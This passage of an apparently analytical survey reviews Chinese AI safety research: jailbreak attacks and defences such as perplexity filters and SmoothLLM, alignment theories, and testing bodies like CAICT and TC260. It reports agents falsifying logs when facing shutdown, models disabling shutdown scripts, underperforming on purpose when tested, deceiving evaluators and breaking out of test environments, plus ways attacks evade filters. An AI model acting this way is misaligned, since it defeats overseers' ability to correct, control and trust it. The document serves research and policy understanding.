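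The 99 percent figure is for the most successful prompts, so it is a poor guide to how well a typical one works. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 complied with 22 percent of requests for private data when testers simply asked, and with an average of 56 percent when they added a jailbreak prompt, an increase of 34 percentage points. Reporting only the 56 percent would overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, because it includes answers the model would have given anyway.

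Li Nan and colleagues divide defences into internal ones, which change the model, and external ones, which check or alter its inputs and outputs. Guo and colleagues use a similar division. They say checks during use are flexible and quick to add but may fail against complicated attacks, while extra training protects better in the long run but requires more time, data and computing power.

One external defence measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Optimisation algorithms often produce strings of characters that no person would write, and a filter can reject these because their perplexity is high. Guo and colleagues describe a version by Alon and Kamfonas that measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model, and also considers the text's length, which greatly reduces the number of harmless requests it rejects. But other researchers have since built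 an optimisation method that produces readable text, as people usually do when they write prompts by hand, and Guo and colleagues report that it gets past such filters.

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, relies on the fact that many optimised attacks stop working after small changes. It makes several copies of a request, changes each at random, gives them all to the model and follows what most of the replies indicate. A harmless request for a pancake recipe should still work with a few wrong letters, but an attack that depends on an exact string of characters may not. The obvious drawback is that the model has to answer several times. The method should also be less effective against an attack written as a story, such as one about a pirate, because the story still makes sense with a few wrong letters.

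Some internal defences use attackers' techniques. Wang and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to a model's training data and attached a secret trigger to them, as in a backdoor attack. Guo and colleagues list this as a way to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

Older research on image models shows that a defence can make a model less capable. In adversarial training, developers include adversarial examples in the training data to teach the model to handle them. Guo and colleagues trace a series of attempts to do this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text and that many multimodal models use to process pictures. Mao and colleagues made CLIP more robust by training it on a fixed set of labelled images, but it became much worse at tasks outside that set. Schlarmann and colleagues trained it without the labels and kept more of its general ability, but it still lost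 some of its ability to represent what images mean. Hossain and Imteaj then changed the training to preserve that too. Each paper improved on the one before, and all three addressed a conflict between robustness and general ability that also affects text-only models.

Developers also need to know whether a defence still works. Jiang and colleagues compare fixed sets of test questions with tests that generate new ones. A fixed set takes few resources to run and its coverage is easy to see, but it soon goes out of date. JADE keeps producing new questions but needs more resources, and it can miss attacks that depend on meaning because it changes only the wording.

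Some of the surveys were slow to appear. The journal received Jiang and colleagues' manuscript in April 2024 and published it 16 months later, in August 2025. Li Nan and colleagues waited less than six months, and Guo and colleagues about four. Much of Jiang and colleagues' discussion of jailbreaks concerns models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so the success rates they give are best read as historical.

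### Where new experiments appear

University rules give Chinese researchers a reason to send new methods to English-language conferences, and Jiang and colleagues appear to do so, judging by the reference list in their survey. Seven of the list's 187 entries name at least one of them, though it gives at most three authors per paper. All seven report new research in English, on subjects including backdoors, stolen prompts and leaks of private data. Five are conference papers and two are preprints.

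Two of the seven are defences. In "text laundering", Jiang and several co-authors had a model paraphrase each input before it reached the protected system, to remove any hidden trigger. ChatGPT did this well, but each request cost money, so they trained the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate its paraphrases, and it came close to ChatGPT's performance. According to the survey's comparison of defences, this kind of cleaning has limited effect on complex triggers. The other defence, Cert-RNN, certifies robustness for recurrent neural networks, an older type of language-processing model. It calculates the full range of outputs that a given range of altered inputs could produce, which makes it possible to prove that none of those inputs changes the model's answer.

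This supports the idea that Chinese researchers publish new methods abroad and surveys at home, but seven papers from one team are not much evidence. The team might also have published experiments in Chinese and not cited them, since the survey cites very little work in Chinese. Surveys are also easier to find because they usually have "jailbreak" or "large language model" in the title, while the title of an article about an experiment may have only the name of its method.

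Chinese journals publish some evaluations. The May 2024 issue of *Journal of Computer Research and Development* had an article by Chen Xuanting and colleagues on how robust the GPT models are in language-processing tasks. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk Analysis and Response Strategies for Large Language Models"), by Jia, Zhang and colleagues, grades the risks of language models. It appeared in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*, and its co-authors include Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

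Jia and colleagues began with real safety incidents. For each one, an AI system and human experts together filled in a "risk label card", a standard form that describes what went wrong. The researchers then rated the risks as high, medium or low using an adapted version of DREAD, a software security scheme that scores a threat on factors such as how much damage it does and how many people it affects. They also separated risks that arise inside the model from those that arise when people use it.

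The result could help a regulator decide which problems to deal with first. It does not measure how well any particular model resists attack, because it comes from an analysis of past incidents, not new tests. A developer checking whether a new filter works would still need an attack success rate.

### What a Chinese survey cites

A reference list shows what a survey's authors considered worth citing, and so gives some idea of what they read. This is how the 187 entries in Jiang and colleagues' list divide by language and type:

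| Type of source | Entries | Share of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints in English | 121 | 64.7% |
| Conference papers in English | 55 | 29.4% |
| Journal articles in English | 7 | 3.7% |
| Web documents in English | 1 | 0.5% |
| Journal articles in Chinese | 3 | 1.6% |

The list has 184 English entries (121 + 55 + 7 + 1), or 98.4 percent of the total. Li Nan and colleagues' list has 137 entries, none in Chinese. Together the two lists have 324 entries, counting works that appear in both lists twice, and three of these, or 0.9 percent, are in Chinese.

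The share of preprints is less reliable than the share of English-language papers, because some papers are cited as preprints even though they later passed peer review. Jiang and colleagues list *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, as a preprint, while Li Nan and colleagues list it under the conference that accepted it. The 121 preprints therefore overstate the number of unreviewed works. The language count isn't affected, since a paper's language is the same in either version.

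Much of the English-language work in the lists is by Chinese researchers, including JADE and the seven papers by Jiang's own team, so the lists do not show that Chinese authors ignore Chinese research. Li Nan and colleagues cite an English paper for each of the several Chinese models they mention, including Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen. This suggests that Chinese researchers are more likely to cite a compatriot's new method if it is published in English.

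All three Chinese articles in the list come from the May 2024 issue of *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, the journal that published the survey. They are an article on the social effects of language models, Chen Xuanting and colleagues' study of robustness, and Li Nan and colleagues' survey of jailbreaks. Authors sometimes cite a journal's recent articles to please its editors, so Jiang and colleagues may have read less in Chinese than even these three citations suggest.

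They did not cite the survey by Liang and colleagues, although it covers many of the same topics and appeared in September 2024, five months before they finished revising their own. They were still adding references after it appeared, since their reference list includes an English preprint from November 2024.

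## Alignment research in Chinese journals

Chinese surveys of jailbreaks come mostly from university departments of computing and cybersecurity. Work on alignment also comes from philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and management scholars. The computing articles on alignment mainly cover how to get a model to follow a set of values. Scholars in other fields more often ask whose values those should be, and a few argue against trying to align models at all.

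### Three Chinese terms

The general word for alignment is 对齐 (*duìqí*), which is also the term for lining up text in Chinese word processors. Philosophers and lawyers usually write 价值对齐 (*jiàzhí duìqí*, "value alignment"). A third term, 超级对齐 (*chāojí duìqí*, "superalignment"), refers to aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them.

The use of the third term, superalignment, varies even within one article. In *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), of Peking University, use 超级对齐 for OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. On the next page they use a shorter form, 超对齐, for the problem of how people can guide systems stronger than themselves. In *Resilience Alignment*, the communication scholars Yu and Jin (2025) treat superalignment as one camp in a public debate,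 opposed to effective accelerationism, whose supporters want faster development. Yu and Jin argue that large models need both.

"Values" is also an imprecise term. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, preferences, interests or values. If a pupil tells a tutoring model to do her homework, a model aligned with her instructions will do it, but one aligned with her interests may not. Chinese authors in both computing and ethics cite this English article but choose different alignment targets from its list.

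### A target taken from Kant

In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (*Journal of Computer Research and Development*, 2023), Yi and Xie of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing chose universal moral values as the target for alignment. The models they tested are now old, but their argument is explicit enough to check step by step.

They began with the at least 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines that governments and other bodies had issued. Some were too vague to guide an engineer, some covered only familiar technical topics such as explainability, and some conflicted with each other. For example, a fully transparent system is easier to attack, so transparency can reduce security.

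To choose among possible principles, Yi and Xie adapted Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In their version, an AI system should act only on principles that people would want all AI systems to follow, and it must treat people as ends and not as means. They then considered two bad outcomes of making a principle *c* binding on every system. S1 is a catastrophe for society or the failure of everything that depends on AI, and S2 is a violation of most people's will. In slightly simplified notation, their score for *c* is

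π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(S1 | c, aⱼ, Mᵢ) × P(S2 | c, aⱼ, Mᵢ)

where the sums run over all models Mᵢ and all tasks aⱼ. A principle passes if its score is below a small threshold. The same test can show how urgently AI needs a principle, by scoring its opposite. If AI systems were free to lie, users could not check what they read, systems would learn from each other's falsehoods, and people would eventually stop using them. Yi and Xie therefore concluded that honesty should be a principle.

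Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a principle fails only if it risks both outcomes. Yi and Xie presumably wanted to rule out principles that lead to either outcome, which would take a different formula. Suppose *c* requires every AI system to answer in rhyming verse. Most people would object, so P(S2) is close to 1, but society would survive, so P(S1) is about 0. The product is about 0, and the principle passes. Yi and Xie had not calculated any scores. They suggested that later researchers estimate the probabilities with simulated societies of AI agents and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

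Yi and Xie also defined when a model counts as aligned with the chosen values. For each value vᵢ, a classifier estimates P(vᵢ | y), the probability that an answer *y* satisfies it. Because human answers are imperfect too, they compared the model's answer with a human answer y\* and called the model sufficiently aligned when the average of Σᵢ |P(vᵢ | y\*) − P(vᵢ | y)| is very small. This definition penalises a model for doing better than people. If the human answer scores 0.8 for honesty, a model that scores 1.0 is as far from alignment as one that scores 0.6.

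Yi and Xie gave ten Chinese and Western models a psychological questionnaire about five foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They asked each question three times and averaged the answers. The newer aligned models scored high on care and fairness, but lower on the other three than LLaMA, which had no alignment training. They attribute this to developers training models not to produce toxic or biased text, which concerns care and fairness, while the other three foundations vary more between cultures.

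The researchers concluded that the models did not fully match human morality, but their chart of results includes no human scores for comparison. When a closed model refused to answer, they entered a fairly neutral answer for it. They acknowledged that the short questionnaire and random variation made the findings uncertain.

Yi and Xie's most useful suggestion is to test moral judgement and moral action separately, since a model may say that lying is wrong when asked and then make up a quotation while writing a press release. The article ends by proposing "equilibrium alignment", based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The model Yi and Xie describe, but did not build, would have a few fixed principles and would learn from its users how to apply them in different cultures.

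### Human ratings as the target

Ji and colleagues set four goals for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability (people can understand its reasoning), controllability and ethicality. Their article appeared in the proceedings of a Chinese computational linguistics conference, not in a journal, and is a shorter counterpart to the group's survey in English.

In practice, they explain, developers often specify the target through human ratings. People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the first model to maximise the average of

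r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*, π is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before this last stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour in search of a high score, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Training a model on a single score can let helpfulness outweigh harm. Ji and colleagues describe a variant, Safe RLHF, that makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping its answers within a safety limit. They recommend checking the result before and after release with red-teaming, simulated scenarios and tools for examining a network's internal workings.

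Xiong (2023), of Tianjin University, had given more theoretical reasons for alignment in *Large Language Model Alignment*, at the same conference a year earlier. He relied on two arguments well known in English. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The other is that systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources. He concluded that intelligence (智) and goodness (善) must develop together, and that research on goodness was lagging behind.

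Later Chinese surveys focus more on measurement. Pu, He and Zhao (2025) reviewed ways of evaluating alignment in a library science journal, including fixed question sets, games and red-teaming. At Tsinghua University's school of public policy, Lü, Li and colleagues (2025) set out four approaches to identifying a model's values. Their title, *听其言，观其行* ("Listen to Their Words, Watch Their Deeds"), adapts a saying of Confucius and reflects the same concern as Yi and Xie's two tests. Chinese authors also publish surveys in English, such as *Beyond Intentions* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers misalignment in 52 pages.

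### The case against value alignment

Xia (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, argued that value alignment is neither possible nor desirable. The paper, *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which covers the philosophy of science and technology.

Xia's case that it is impossible begins with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and floods the house. Xia thought the broom was too stupid to understand that anyone who asks for water also means "not too much", whereas many writers use the story as a warning about powerful machines. To understand what people leave unsaid, a machine would need common sense, and Xia argued that much of this is unwritten skill, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how a nurse moves a patient. A machine would also have to know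 which facts matter at a given moment, without first working through all those that don't.

According to Xia, people have common sense because they have fragile bodies with needs, which make some things matter to them and others not. A machine with real common sense would therefore need a vulnerable body too. But such a machine would develop its own values, which might be hostile to people.

He argued that alignment is undesirable even if it is possible. People disagree about values, and values change over time. Fixing one set of values in a machine could entrench those of the dominant group, often middle-class white men in the West, and give more power to whoever operates the machine.

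Xia proposed replacing alignment with "value symbiosis", in which people and machines would benefit from each other's existence and recognise each other's values. They would avoid competition by occupying different niches, with machines in deserts, for instance, and people on sunny plains. In Xia's view, machines should not control the production of every resource or become more general in their abilities than people.

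The argument about common sense is now the weaker half. Current language models can advise on where to stand in a lift, although a nurse's touch is harder to learn from text. Understanding people also does not make a model safe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an English-language preprint, partly from Tsinghua, reporting 14,400 simulations of crises such as wars and pandemics with 12 models. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them, and those that reasoned better were often more dangerous. This result does not fit well with Xia's view that today's failures come from a lack of intelligence.

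His remedy also requires people to choose values for machines, which he rejects. Whoever limits the machines' abilities, keeps them in their niche and gives them a capacity for empathy will be choosing such values, including mutual recognition.

His point about disagreement is stronger. *Mission Impossible* (2026), an English-language paper, makes it more precise by showing that no single policy can satisfy groups with consistent but conflicting moral judgements about the same action in the same situation, except in degenerate cases. For example, if one group thinks a model should help a teenager keep a friendship secret from her parents and another thinks it must not, any answer will go against one group's view. Yi and Xie could reply that a model might follow a few shared principles everywhere and otherwise adapt to each community. That works if the groups live apart, but if they share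 a school, someone still has to decide what the model does there.

Wang Huanchao, of the Tencent Research Institute, also argues that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment runs in more than one direction. Sun and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, build on Xia and worry about "reverse value alignment", in which people gradually adopt the values of AI, beginning with small habits such as phrasing questions to suit a machine. They propose limits on each system's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence. They offer little evidence that people's values have changed, and limiting one system's lifespan would do little if its successor had the same effect.

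### Natural justice as a universal value

In *The goal of AI value alignment*, Gan and Peng (2026) defended a universal target for alignment, though they did not cite Xia. They argued that AI should follow "natural justice", which they defined using game theory and called the only moral law that really exists.

A player treats all similar games involving any of the same players as rounds of one long game with no fixed end. The player cooperates in the first round. After that, it cooperates to reward players who kept to the rules and withholds cooperation to punish those who broke them. If the player itself broke the rules in the previous round, it makes amends by cooperating, whatever the others did.

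In this theory, players cooperate by playing their part in an outcome that is stable, efficient and fair. An outcome is stable if no player gains by changing strategy alone, efficient if no player can gain without another losing, and fair if all players' gains are equal once each is multiplied by a weight.

The weights strongly affect how the gain is split. Suppose a person would get 2 units without cooperation and an AI system 4, and together they can get 12, a gain of 6 to share. With equal weights, each gains 3. Gan and Peng mention that players could instead be weighted by their share of the original payoffs, which gives the person a weight of 1/3 and the system 2/3. Making the weighted gains equal then gives the person a gain of 4 and the system a gain of 2. Gan and Peng leave open how to choose the weights in a society of people and machines, though this choice is a large part of disagreements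 about fairness.

They argued that natural justice would win under each of three methods: looking for a worldwide consensus, asking what people would choose without knowing their own position in society, and holding a vote. They predicted the results without polling anyone. As evidence of a consensus, they quoted Confucius and Mozi, among others. They acknowledged that scholars dispute whether Confucius's "love people" covered everyone or only the upper classes, but chose the universal reading.

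An AI that follows natural justice would punish operators who broke an agreement by ending its cooperation with them, which would also conflict with the controllability that Ji and colleagues want. The scheme also depends on players being able to reward and punish each other. Gan and Peng asked whether AI would still follow natural justice if it became so strong that people could no longer affect the outcome, but they did not answer the question.

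### Law as the target

Legal scholars can avoid some of this disagreement by aligning AI with law. In *On the Value Alignment between Law and Technology in Smart Taxation*, Xu and Dong (2025), of Fudan University, aimed to align AI with the principles of tax law. They sorted familiar AI problems by the principle each one threatens. Power-seeking and a lack of accountability threaten the rule of law, bias and poor generalisation threaten fairness between taxpayers, and hallucination threatens efficiency. They proposed better data, human review, legal rights for taxpayers and duties that apply in advance.

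Tax law gives officials a more definite standard than "human values" does, but it covers only tax. In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, Wang Shao (2026) argued more generally that ethics cannot complete value alignment by itself and needs law at the supervision and liability stages. The English-language *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, asking which laws particular systems should follow and how to test whether they obey those laws in real settings.

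### Deception, oversight and loss of control

Many of the questions in Chinese articles on alignment also appear in English ones, and often come from them. The emphasis on mutual recognition between people and machines and the use of Confucian texts as evidence of a universal morality are more distinctive. Chinese and English articles differ most clearly in how they treat deception, the oversight of stronger models and loss of control.

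Ji and colleagues treat deception as a technical problem. They describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being tested and reproduced more slowly during the test. Sun and Wang Jue treat deception as both a technical and a social problem, because companies may present a product as aligned when it isn't. They cite a 2024 article devoted to deceptive value alignment, by Yan Hongxiu and Li Yang, in a Chinese social science journal.

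Yi and Xie give one paragraph to the problem of supervising models that outperform people, the last of their seven challenges. Ji and colleagues explain several proposed methods for doing this. In one, each generation of AI helps people supervise the next. This assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. In another, two systems debate in front of a human judge, which assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a lie.

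Chinese researchers have tested such ideas, but the experiments that Concordia AI lists from early 2025 were published in English. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu had people judge criticisms of an answer, and then criticisms of those criticisms, instead of the answer itself. This was often easier and more accurate, though current models were poor at criticising their own work in this way. Researchers at Alibaba found that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

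Xia treats loss of control as a philosophical problem, and Gan and Peng treat it as an open question. It is also a policy problem, and in January 2025 the standards committee TC260 released a draft plan that included future standards on loss of control and alignment. The plan proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but according to Concordia AI it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide.

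## Chinese institutes that study and test AI safety

University researchers write most of the Chinese journal articles on AI safety, but bodies close to the state run the best-known tests of commercial models and write the standards companies have to meet. China has no single agency for this work. A think tank under the industry ministry tests models, a committee guided by the internet regulator drafts standards, and a network with its address at Tsinghua University represents the country abroad.

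### Who does the research

In July 2026 Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups in Chinese frontier AI safety, the study of risks from the most capable models. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), 20 of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Two years earlier, in *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI had named only 11 groups. These figures measure published research, so they may barely reflect testing by institutions that mainly issue reports and standards.

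| Institution | Who backs it | Main task | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Universities and research funders, sometimes with company partners | Research and teaching | Technical papers in English, surveys in Chinese |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government | Developing AI and supporting the industry | Test sets, evaluation platforms, monitoring models |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government | Scientific research | Papers, often with other institutions |
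| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Policy advice and product testing | Reports, graded test results, certificates |
| TC260 | National standards body, guided by the internet regulator | Drafting standards | Standards, risk frameworks, research reports |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | City of Beijing | Safety work for the city | Evaluations, audit tools |
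| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government | Developing AI | Conferences, joint statements with foreign scientists |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Member institutions; its exact tie to the government is unclear | Representing China abroad | Events, joint company commitments |

Much of the universities' recent work is about agents. A group at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile gave agents built on ten leading models tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some falsified logs when they faced a possible shutdown. Models that reasoned better did not behave better overall, but they deceived less and broke rules more openly, giving reasons for it. The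 test doesn't measure how often agents at work will face tasks that they can't finish honestly.

Yang Min's team at Fudan University in Shanghai automated the creation of such tests. Ordinary code manages the files and databases, which have to stay consistent, while a language model generates the dialogue. The weaker agents they tested did harm through incompetence, and the stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate work. Researchers at Tianjin University built a system that detects an incident while an agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. They report success rates above 90 percent at each stage.

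Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry. Safety is not its stated focus, but it produces some of the most widely used safety tools. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the summary of their longer survey, Elmgren and Guest (2024) list the lab's evaluation platform OpenCompass, which includes foreign tests of truthfulness and of robustness to adversarial attack, and FLAMES, a test of value alignment. In 2026 the lab released AgentDoG, a set of models that review an agent's actions and identify the source of the risk, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. To test AgentDoG, the lab assembled 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools.

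Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences often publish with other institutions. They worked with Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to build PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into computer networks. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a 2025 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, some of the seven models tested could exploit a single weakness, but they did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat. But by September 2026, TC260 was warning that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments.

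Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. In early 2026 the institute released a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an AI agent then spreading rapidly in China. The similarly named Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops advanced AI. Elmgren and Guest thought it contributed most to safety by bringing people together, through an annual conference with a safety forum and through meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.

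Almost all of this work depends on established institutions. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign non-profits that want to fund this work must register an office or go through a Chinese partner. Concordia AI, the source of much of what English readers know about these bodies, is independent of the universities and ministries, but it has joined TC260's safety working group and worked with Shanghai AI Lab.

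### A CAICT evaluation, from registration to results

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. It recruits companies with the AI Industry Alliance, a trade group in which it has a leading role. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register products for this year's round, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results.

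The round's five categories cover AI systems, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. They include tests of coding models, AI smartphones, and agents that automate security tasks.

In 2025, CAICT evaluated 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It tested them on three kinds of task, looking for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malicious software.

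| Task | What the model has to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Write a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks |
| Code-to-code | Rewrite an existing program | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code-to-text | Explain a program | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

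CAICT then gave each model one of four risk grades, rating one model controllable, three low, nine medium and two high. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI explains how CAICT turned the percentages into grades, so their accounts don't show how much better a medium-risk model would have to do to be rated low.

CAICT also found that 9.5 percent of outputs in the text-to-code test could do real harm without any changes. In 1,000 attempts, a rate of 32.7 percent means 327 working attack programs. Of these, 95 would be ready to use if the 9.5 percent is a share of all outputs, but only about 31 if it is a share of the working programs. A rejection rate below 40 percent also doesn't mean an attack success rate above 60 percent, because a model that fails to refuse may still write a program that doesn't run.

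CAICT has withheld the names of the models behind most of its results. A software company choosing between a Qwen model and a GLM model can learn that two of the 15 models are high-risk, but not whether either of its options is one of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 models, which found that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them. Publishing the names would therefore matter more in China than in a country where developers routinely release their own results.

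Anonymous results also make it harder to check CAICT's independence. CAICT wrote the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) with Alibaba Cloud and more than thirty other organisations, and it shares the copyright with Alibaba Cloud. A year later, nine of the 15 coding models CAICT graded were Alibaba's. There is no sign that these ties affected the grades, and a testing body has good reasons to know the industry well. But if the results named the models, outsiders could rerun the tests and check the grades.

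CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a "200% surge" in harmful output when testers tried to induce it. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, which could have risen from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 30 percent to 90. A joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, was more precise, finding that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, presumably because a filter that checks only the final answer would miss it.

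The scope of the published tests has changed from year to year. The 2024 version covered a model's "appeal for power" and its inclination against humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025, which CAICT published that May, covered only hallucination. *ChinAI #343* notes that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination tests made things up more than 10 percent of the time. In February 2026 CAICT announced a second version of the benchmark, which adds deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, CAICT's first results that year were for agents that run on a user's own device. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests planned for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

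### Why CAICT gave loss of control a lower priority

In November 2025 CAICT published a long report on AI safety along with the full results for the coding models. It proposed prioritizing risks by how severe and how likely the harm would be and how mature the technology is. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, these criteria produced four levels.

Severe and likely risks from current systems have high priority. Chatbot data leaks in certain industries have medium priority because they are common but do relatively little damage. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence have "medium-low priority" because CAICT considered them very severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage can have low priority.

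CAICT's ranking counts some of the same evidence twice. A technology is unlikely to do harm soon largely because it is immature, so loss of control ranks lower under both criteria. "Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. If a chatbot leak is certain to expose 10,000 people and a loss-of-control disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming 100 million, the expected number of people harmed is 10,000 for the leak and 100,000 for the disaster, even before considering that a disaster is worse than a leaked phone number. CAICT's order looks right if the chance of disaster is one in a million, because the expected number harmed by it falls to 100.

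CAICT called for long-term monitoring of the risk and technical preparation for it, and three months later it included loss of control in its benchmark. Some of its evidence was weak. As one example of AI developing self-awareness, it cited agents conversing in a non-human language, but computers routinely exchange data in non-human formats.

CAICT also compared Chinese and foreign tests. It found that their methods overlap but their topics differ, with foreign tests giving more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests to compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The Chinese jailbreak surveys similarly emphasize legal duties. Some Chinese testers do examine frontier risks. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, and its *AI Safety in China* archive includes a May 2026 report whose main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while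 loss-of-control safety was stagnating.

### What TC260 adds to the research record

TC260 belongs to the national standards body, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Until 2026 it handled AI safety mainly in a group that also dealt with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9.

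Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group. His four deputies come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. People from the institutions that test models therefore also lead the drafting of the testing standards. This should help research findings get into the standards quickly, but it gives a few institutions a lot of influence over what counts as a safe model. At the first meeting, Zhou suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

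TC260's 2026 report on agents groups 11 threats by whether they arise when an agent perceives, plans, remembers or acts. If a cook's AI assistant reads a web page with a hidden instruction about saucepans, the problem starts in perception. If the assistant stores the instruction and recommends the same saucepan every week, the problem is now in memory, and cleaning up the web page won't fix it. The committee concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It proposed eight standards and wants six of them within a year or two. Concordia AI expects a basic security framework for agents to come first.

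A broader document followed on 14 September 2026, when TC260 released the third version of its voluntary framework for governing AI risks at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. TC260 had published the first version in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator were among the bodies that drafted the third version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released").

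TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society, including loss of human control. Jailbreaks come under inherent risks, in an entry that covers adversarial examples and malicious instructions that make a model bypass its guardrails and produce "illegal information" (违法信息). What counts as a failure depends partly on the law, as it does in the survey by Jiang and colleagues.

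The entry on unexpected behaviour is closer to English-language writing on alignment. TC260 warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that did worse on purpose once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. Ten months earlier, CAICT had treated loss of control as a distant possibility. TC260 described behaviour that developers and testers had already seen, though in models far short of the general intelligence CAICT had in mind.

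TC260 ran no tests for the framework and attributes the shutdown and test-evasion cases to industry reports. The document resembles a survey article, except that a regulator endorses its choice of risks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!") that the framework isn't binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He considered the main change since the second version to be its attention to agents and robots, whose mistakes can cause physical damage.

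The framework is also easier for foreigners to read than most Chinese documents on the subject, because TC260 published its own English translation in the same file. The English headings almost always translate 安全 as "safety", even though the inherent "safety risks" include theft of model weights and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies.

### A second benchmark from the same ministry

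In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body led by the industry ministry, began work on its own AI safety benchmark. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and invited companies and experts to help, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. It published the notice on a Monday and set the application deadline for the Tuesday.

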